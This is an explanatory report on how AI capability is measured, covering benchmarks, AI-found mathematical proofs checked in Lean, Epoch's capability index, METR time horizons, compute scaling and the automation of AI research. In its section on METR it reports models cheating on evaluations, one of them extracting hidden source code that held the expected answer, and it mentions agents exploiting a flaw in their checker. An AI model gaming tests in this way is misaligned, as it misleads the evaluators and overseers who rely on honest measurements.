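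Leading models differ slightly in their strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so a company that used the overall scores to choose a model for writing software would have picked the lower-scoring model for that work.

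The weighting of tasks can also decide which system ranks first. GDPx, a test of 206 professional tasks from 14 specialised data suppliers, covers areas such as chip design, law, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describe it as bad at software engineering. They leave out government and real estate to follow the fields where they think leading models will matter most. That is a reasonable choice for an investor, but the omitted fields count as much as the others in judging whether a system is superhuman in general.

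An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If a system scores 90, 90, 90 and 1 on four abilities, its ordinary average is 68, but its geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is only 29. A comment on Hong and colleagues' post cites a similar calculation for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Its score on a set of ten abilities fell from 57% to about 24% once the calculation penalised unevenness. The lower score is a better guide to jobs that need every ability at once, while the higher one is a better guide to work that a manager can divide up.

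Users also have to know where a system's weaknesses are. Suppose one system fails at random on 5% of all tasks, and another always fails on one type of task that makes up 5% of the work. Their averages are the same, but the second system is much better if the user knows about the bad type, because a person can take over those tasks. If nobody knows, the system will keep failing on them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence (2026)* argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

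Some weaknesses are shrinking fast. ARC-AGI-3 was used to show what models couldn't do, but within months a model had a nearly perfect score, and the rate on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work and tried Fable 5.2 before its release, says the model "almost" meets his standard for AGI, which is being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thinks the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own failed runs is an example. The experiment ran and the report was readable, but the conclusion was wrong.

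Models can improve on average and still do badly at particular tasks, which the average alone would not show. Carlini noted in 2023 that GPT-4, though more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in most respects, couldn't get through a full game of chess without a few illegal moves.

### What can distort the comparison

Several of these tests might have had different results if their designers had chosen different people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)*, a survey of such comparisons, includes a test of medical diagnosis in which an AI system beat doctors. The cases were difficult ones from a medical journal, but the doctors were generalists who couldn't search for information. Specialists who could look things up might have done much better. The survey sets the human score at 100% for a test of office work and another of household robots because the designers chose tasks that people routinely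 do, although office workers might actually score lower.

Tests can overstate a model's ability if their questions, or close copies, are in its training data, because the model can then recall answers that people have to work out. Withholding questions, as ARC-AGI-3 does with most of its games, reduces this risk. But developers can still train models on thousands of similar puzzles, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the exam. Although this training may produce a useful skill, it makes the score a poor guide to how the model would handle a problem nobody had anticipated.

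A test also stops being informative once models score close to the maximum. AI systems stayed below 20% on the first version of ARC for about five years, until 2024. The designers responded with a harder second version and then with ARC-AGI-3, which stayed informative for about half a year. The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam has the opposite problem. When every system scores zero, the test can't distinguish a system that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress.

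This turnover also affects how capable models seem overall. Designers look for tasks that people can do and models can't, and they retire the ones that models have mastered, so the newest tests make models look weak. When Epoch dropped its chart-making task, for instance, it removed a success from the average. But when companies announce a new model, they report the tests on which it did best. A reader who follows only the newest tests could underestimate models, and one who follows only company announcements could overestimate them.

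## Discoveries in mathematics and science by language-model systems

Unsolved problems avoid some of the distortions in tests. Nobody knows the answer, so it can't be in a model's training data, and the model is compared with every specialist who has tried and failed. But the problems aren't chosen at random, and companies announce successes more readily than failures. Reported discoveries can therefore show that language-model systems sometimes solve such problems, but not how often.

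In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. In November, OpenAI released a method for linear programming, a standard tool for planning and scheduling. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that the number of steps the method takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. In December, according to the news site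 GeekRadar, one of OpenAI's models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

Three other cases show how differently people and models can divide the work.

### A conjecture about logic puzzles

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a row of switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "A up, B down, C up", and at least one of the three must be in its named position. 许 (2026) explains in a Chinese newspaper report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, that many tasks in chip design and scheduling can be reduced to this problem. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

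Programs can do better than trying every setting, but the work still grows exponentially with every known method. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that it always will. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* switches. If *c* were 0.1, ten extra switches would double this minimum. Computer scientists then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network.

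In October 2026 models at two companies refuted it independently. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm needs about

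2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps, times a factor that grows much more slowly. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* takes the place of the constant *c*. It shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* is small enough for the hypothesis to hold.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 1 for a puzzle with 65,536 switches and falls to ½ only at 2^256 switches, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's exact settings that even the faster version of the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The discovery changed what theorists believe about computation, but it does not help with practical problems such as scheduling a factory.

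People did most of their work on this result after the models had finished. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and verify its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. 许 reports that they received no pay and signed no confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. Two other researchers soon posted simpler proofs. Both companies also supplied proofs in Lean. OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, and Szeider confirmed that its formal statement is the right one.

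### Two exponents that had seemed fixed

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9 contains three such numbers, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. A good method is to sort the list, then take each number in turn and move two markers inwards from the ends to look for a pair that cancels it. This takes about n² steps for a list of *n* numbers.

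A related benchmark, all-pairs shortest paths, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two towns on a map. The standard method, from 1962, checks each town in turn to see whether travelling through it would shorten any of the other routes. This takes about n³ steps for *n* towns.

Researchers had found slight improvements to both methods, but none that lowered the exponents 2 and 3 by any fixed amount. They conjectured that no method could do so and, as with 3-SAT, based many other hardness results on that assumption. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Simplifying a proof is also a demanding way to check it, since it requires understanding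 why each part is there.

The practical gain is again tiny. If the old and new methods were otherwise equally fast, the new exponent would save less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. Saving half the steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. But the conjecture ruled out any fixed improvement to the exponent, so this one refutes it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, but irregularly. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a limit on this irregularity, now called the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by pretending that each whole number *x* has a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. This predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, which is 129 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error for numbers up to *n* never grows much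 faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

Mathematicians proved in 1896 that the percentage error in the estimate of the number of primes up to *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, but for the next 130 years nobody could prove an error limit close to √*n*. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved a weaker limit of roughly n^(7/8). For numbers up to a trillion, that is about 32 billion, compared with a million for √*n*. Aaronson considers this limit enough for most of the uses number theorists had for the full Riemann hypothesis.

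Anthropic's Claude had also tried the problem and failed. In August Anthropic described a smaller result that Claude had found when asked to prove the hypothesis. Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

The successful attempt depended much more on a person. Alpöge started from a version of the hypothesis, proved long ago, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof of that version, by Sergei Stepanov, uses multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated. Mathematicians can detect repeated roots by differentiating a polynomial, but they have no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge guided Claude to a setting that seemed to offer a substitute.

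The substitute chained together theta lifts, constructions from a different part of number theory, so that each link replaced one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge says Claude supplied dozens of comparable ideas and "far outpaced" him near the end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of this account. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published one of the ingredients, to 16 November.

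On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have written in total. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge's short outline of the argument hasn't helped much. One specialist told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, that only the Lean version made the argument worth taking seriously.

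### What a proof checked in Lean guarantees

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, so even obvious steps must be proved. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short classic proof that assumes a computer can quickly combine a few simple operations. The author had found this assumption so obvious that an earlier account of the proof didn't mention it, but proving it in Lean is very complicated.

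The work of translating proofs into a formal language used to limit what people could check by computer. Claude agents have since translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics for it beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

A computer can still check the wrong thing. If someone defined "prime" so that no number qualified, Lean would correctly accept a proof that every prime is larger than a million. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

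1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof does not exploit a fault in Lean. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

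The fourth check matters because Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could find another such bug, much as the agents in Genewein and colleagues' simulated conference found a flaw in their checker. But two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

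According to Aaronson, by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, while several AI results without one had failed. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of it that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

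Lean checks the code of a proof but not the explanation in ordinary language that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean proof don't correspond. Anyone reading the written version would therefore be following an argument that no computer had checked.

Lean can check proofs that no person can follow, so the evaluation problem largely does not apply when language models are trained and tested on proofs.

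### Ciphers and laboratory results

Outside mathematics, solving historical ciphers comes closest to this standard. AFP reported in *"Mixed feelings": AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) that the engineer Carter Church took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

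No program certifies these solutions, but for long texts the evidence is nearly as strong as a proof, because the wrong key usually turns a cipher into gibberish. A key that turns several pages into coherent French that fits the people and events of 1809 leaves little doubt. The evidence is much weaker for short texts. Many different keys would turn a ten-letter message into something readable, and a model's output could convince a user that the wrong one is correct.

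The ciphers are weaker evidence of originality. The person who wrote the 1809 letter knew what it said, so the model recovered human knowledge instead of adding to it. Many of the ciphers may also have received only occasional attention from amateurs, whereas generations of the best mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

Laboratory findings, such as the confirmed predictions of Google's Co-Scientist, add to human knowledge but are harder to judge than proofs, because an experiment can give a positive result by luck. If a system proposes 20 worthless hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a discovery. Repeating the experiments would expose most of these false positives, but that takes weeks or months, while a computer can recheck a proof at any time.

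### New concepts or old ones combined

The mathematical results show that language models can do more than repeat what people already know. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an especially clear example. Researchers treated the hypothesis as a working assumption, so a model that only repeated its sources would have built on it too.

A weaker claim is that the models recombine human ideas but can't form new ones, as the abstraction barrier would predict. Published opinions give this claim some support. After a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, the mathematician Tim Gowers said it had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Quanta Magazine reports that Gowers added that no human deserved credit for the solution.

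Terence Tao's comments on fluid equations suggest the same conclusion. In September, Tao (2026) described how Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with substantial help from AI, had extended a strategy developed by two other mathematicians. The strategy builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples, with each round amplifying the next until the flow breaks down. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote in November that the pair's newer Navier–Stokes proof followed one of the routes experts had expected. On a first look, it seemed to him that the Riemann proof drew on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, similarly saw in it most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

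Others see more novelty in the Riemann proof. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compares it to Move 37, which AlphaGo played in 2016 and expert commentators first took for a mistake. Alpöge describes the chain of theta lifts as a step that would astonish other specialists. The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to the proof's "new ideas", though they certified only its correctness, not its originality.

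It is too early to decide between these views, because hardly anyone understands the longest proofs yet. A new concept usually shows its value when other people use it on problems it wasn't made for, which takes years. Requiring more than a recombination of known ideas is also a demanding standard. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem largely by connecting two existing areas of mathematics, and few people would call that unoriginal. If language models can only combine known ideas, but can do so across all of mathematics at once, they could still outperform people at most research that doesn't need a new concept.

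### Why the cases do not establish general capability

Successes are easier to find out about than failures. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried for the October release. If that figure covers the same 372 solved problems, the system failed on at least 3,300 others. For most other announcements, nobody outside the company knows the number of failures. The number of attempts before the 14-million-token run that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also unknown.

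However, solving even a few per cent of a set of open problems would be extraordinary for a person. Nobody has given a large group of mathematicians the same problems and the same few weeks, so there is no human success rate for comparison.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, responds to the concern that AI companies might choose famous problems that happen to suit their models. He points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis decades in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. That makes it better evidence than a problem nobody had mentioned beforehand. Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. This category is very large, but much professional work lies outside it.

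The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the Riemann proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, which he argues a general intelligence would not have needed (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, 2026). This is a fair reading of that case, which resembles the period in chess when a strong player with an engine could beat an engine alone. The objection doesn't apply to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, where the model found the core algorithm by itself, or to most of OpenAI's October results, which Torres says came from a single prompt.

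P versus NP, the question of whether answers that are quick to check are always quick to find, is still open. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates it with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in an instant by looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possibilities.

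Fortnow believes that settling P versus NP requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) reports that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his own proofs, and that he failed to imagine it would soon be finding proofs itself. The lack of a solution to P versus NP is evidence only against the idea that AI can now prove whatever its owners ask. It doesn't show that people are better than AI at mathematics, since no person has solved the problem either.

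Ordinary work provides better evidence against generality. In the same autumn, Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's routine tasks, and none could do them as well as an employee. Internal models made the largest discoveries and might have done better on these tasks, but nobody has reported an internal model that handles such work as reliably as it handles Lean-checked mathematics.

Even within mathematics, research involves more than finding proofs. Tao (2026) warned in September that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could hold back its field. Engineers already model fluids well without a solution, so much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while working on it. A solution that nobody can learn from would not provide those methods, and it would leave people with less reason to work on the problem.

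OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise the effort to understand them. A human mathematician who refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have to explain the proof to colleagues and answer their questions, but OpenAI left much of that work to the two people who had proposed the hypothesis.

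## Trends in capability and the automation of AI research

A discovery is a single event, so even a long list of them gives little idea of how fast language models are improving. Repeated measurements on one scale can give a rate. If people also have a place on that scale, the rate gives an estimate of when models will pass them:

years until crossing = (human level − model's level) / points gained per year

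Using the trend in model scores to predict when models will match the best human experts requires knowing what the experts would score, and for general capability that figure is usually missing or disputed. Suppose the best model scores 174 on some index, the top score rises by 14 points a year, and the best human experts would score 188. Models would match the experts in one year. If the experts' true score could be anywhere from 174 to 230, models could match them at any time from now to four years from now. In chess, the human score was known fairly well because programs and people played each other while the programs were catching up.

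### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts models on one scale by combining their scores on 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI explains. The index can continue after models have mastered a benchmark, because some models have taken both the older tests and the harder new ones. In simplified form, a model with capability *C* should get this score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

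score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If *a* = 1, a model that scores 88% on a test is 2 units above a model that scores 50% on it. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 88% on that test and 50% on a hard one, and model C takes only the hard test and scores 88%. C is then 4 units above A, although they have no test in common. Epoch rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

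The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Before then, according to Epoch AI, it rose by 6 points a year. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, but according to Epoch AI no model since has held it for much more than three months.

Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 on 9 November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch's trend line, fitted to the 13 record-setting models up to June, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. The new record is about five months ahead of the trend but still within that range, at its upper limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call it "just one data point" in Epoch's newsletter.

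The index rates only models, so it can't show when they overtake people. Adding people to it would be difficult because a single score can't place the same person above a model on one skill and below it on another. Most adults, for example, solve nearly all of the abstract puzzles in some benchmarks but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Separate scales for each skill would solve this, but they would give several overtaking dates instead of one, some of them already past.

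A single score also hides differences between a model's abilities. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a difference of about five months of progress at the current rate. Lee's overall figure for Astra was 166, three points below Epoch's November figure, so revisions can amount to two or three months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the statistical method Epoch has since adopted, which gives better-justified error ranges and direct comparisons, such as a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

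Tim H (2026) describes a weakness of the new method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The curve in the formula never reaches 100%, so a program has to replace a perfect score with one just below it. The choice of replacement can matter because 99.9% lies about 1.5 times as far above the curve's midpoint as 99%.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that a point on a capability scale has no fixed size, unlike a degree Celsius, which is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. A model with a higher score is probably better, but the scale may not show how much better. The claim that progress sped up from 6 to 14 points a year depends on a point representing the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale.

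There is some evidence that the distances between models on such a scale are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices fall when quality stays the same. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Removing the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly figure by 0.49 log points. Depending on the direction, a change of that size would make the yearly fall 21% or 70%.

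### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit with a plainer meaning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, where "length" means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

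1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give four hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, generally with the same instructions and tools.
3. A program fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.

One way to write the curve is

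success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of 8 hours and *b* = 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A long list of short problems doesn't count as a long task, because many people or many copies of a model could share it out.

Progress on this measure has been faster than at least one careful forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

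On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same article gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for this time horizon, which is a tenfold increase per year. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon grew a little less than fourfold per year. Epoch AI also found that growth in the horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. This supports the acceleration in the ECI, because the horizon is measured in hours of human work, which don't depend on how Epoch spaces the ECI's scale.

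The estimates for long tasks are rough, however. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a March review of its methods, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The test then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 took people eight hours or more, even after METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of such tasks in January. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are estimates.

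Cheating is another source of error. According to METR's summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. If newer models cheat more and reviewers miss some of it, the measured horizon will grow faster than real ability.

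A long time horizon also doesn't mean that a model is ready for an employee's job. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knows a project works faster. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can grade them. Agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, and in the November update no model reached the human standard on open-ended work that needs judgement. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the way many people infer from the chart that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

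METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differ widely. If a field's horizon is a hundredth of software's and both grow tenfold a year, that field is two years behind. If its horizon grows more slowly than software's, the gap widens.

No time horizon corresponds to human-level performance. METR sets a task's length using only successful attempts by human professionals, who would not succeed at every task. A model with a 40-hour horizon could therefore be better or worse than the professionals at 40-hour tasks.

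### Scaling laws and effective compute

Forecasts that look further ahead often start from what goes into the models. A scaling law relates the average penalty in pretraining, *L*, to the amount of computation, *C*:

L(C) = E + A / C^b

*E* is the penalty that would remain with unlimited computation, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate *A* and *b* from small training runs, then use the formula to predict the result of a large one before paying for it. If *b* is 0.05, using ten times the computation removes only about 11% of the penalty above *E*, and removing half of it takes about a million times the computation.

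Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes fail. These laws also describe how well a model predicts human text, so a developer can't use them to determine which new tasks a larger model will be able to do.

Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the computation, the same chips can do three times as much. Genewein and colleagues therefore multiply three growth rates to get the growth of effective compute.

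| Source of growth | Increase per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times |

One projection assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, a figure rounded down and described as conservative because one estimate puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. But small errors in the rates that multiply to give yearly growth compound over time. If those rates were 1.3, 2 and 2, effective compute would grow 5.2-fold a year and about 14-million-fold in ten years.

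How much capability the extra compute would add is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues think capability could grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between. Effective compute grew steadily for a decade, yet the ECI rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and by 14 a year afterwards. Evidently, how developers used the compute mattered as well as how much they had.

Even if models gained no new abilities, the same trends would make their existing ones cheaper to use. If the cost of a given piece of AI work falls fourfold a year, work that costs a billion dollars today will cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Genewein and colleagues expect this to turn much of today's AI work into a commodity. Users have seen less of these savings so far. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price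 per token fell.

### What could bend the curve

Developers may run out of human-written text. If a developer tripled its training text every year, a stock ten times the size of today's training set would last only about two years. The usual reply is that models can learn from their own attempts instead, as they already do in reinforcement learning. This argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a program can check millions of attempts, but less convincing for fields where useful feedback is scarce.

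Text that models write themselves may also be a poor substitute for human text. Suppose a rare word makes up one in every thousand words of a training text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand words. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear, in which case a second model trained only on that output would never learn it, and neither would its successors. Over many rounds, uncommon facts and styles disappear, and mistakes can build up. The remedy is to keep human text in the mixture and to select what models write. AlphaZero trained entirely on its own games and kept improving, because the rules of chess decided who had won. Where selection depends on a grader's opinion, it is limited by the evaluation problem.

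Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, an annual budget of $100 billion would reach about $950 trillion in ten years, several times the world's annual output. Data centres also need power stations and transmission lines, which take years to build. Bogaart and colleagues report findings by the Epoch researchers Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You that growth in new computing capacity has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant.

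Even with flat spending, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold growth a year. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined limits on computing power, electricity and data up to 2030 and found that they could probably be overcome. Growth could therefore continue for several years and still slow well before effective compute had grown ten-billion-fold.

Research may get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose it takes a year to double the efficiency of algorithms, and each doubling needs twice as much research effort as the one before. With a fixed staff, the next doublings take two years and then four. The usual counter-argument is that AI systems will do the research. More efficient algorithms let a company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, so each doubling adds to the effort available for the next.

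| Research effort after each doubling | Years for successive doublings |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1, 2, 4 … |
| 1.5 times as much | 1, 1.33, 1.78 … |
| 2 times as much | 1, 1, 1 … |
| 3 times as much | 1, 0.67, 0.44 … |

In the last row, the total time never exceeds three years, however many doublings there are. This is called hyperbolic growth, and taken literally it reaches infinity on a definite date. Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits to slow any real process long before then, producing an S-shaped curve, but they add that nobody knows where those limits lie for AI research. For example, experiments need chips as well as ideas, so a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whether AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty is an empirical question.

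### Whether AI speeds up its own development

The leading developers have all published figures on the automation of AI research. Anthropic's figures come from an October securities filing, which Infobae reported, and a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers its agents' work in October. Decrypt described Google DeepMind's findings in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

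| Developer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code contributions written by Claude, September | Over 90% |
| Anthropic | Research and development work led by Claude, August | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided, October | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |
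| Google DeepMind | Speed-up in its own AI progress | None significant |

Most of these figures are compatible, because they measure different things. A program that Claude writes under an engineer's direction counts towards Anthropic's 90%, and a similar one at Google would count towards the 88%. Anthropic also reports more than 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024, but more code doesn't mean proportionally faster research. If coding takes up 40% of a project and AI does nine-tenths of it instantly, the project still takes 64% as long as before. Anthropic's 26% is weaker evidence, because it is based on ratings by the company's own models. The figures behind OpenAI's average range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

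Google DeepMind's explanations for the speed of recent progress appear to conflict. In October the lab credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements might concern different models or periods.

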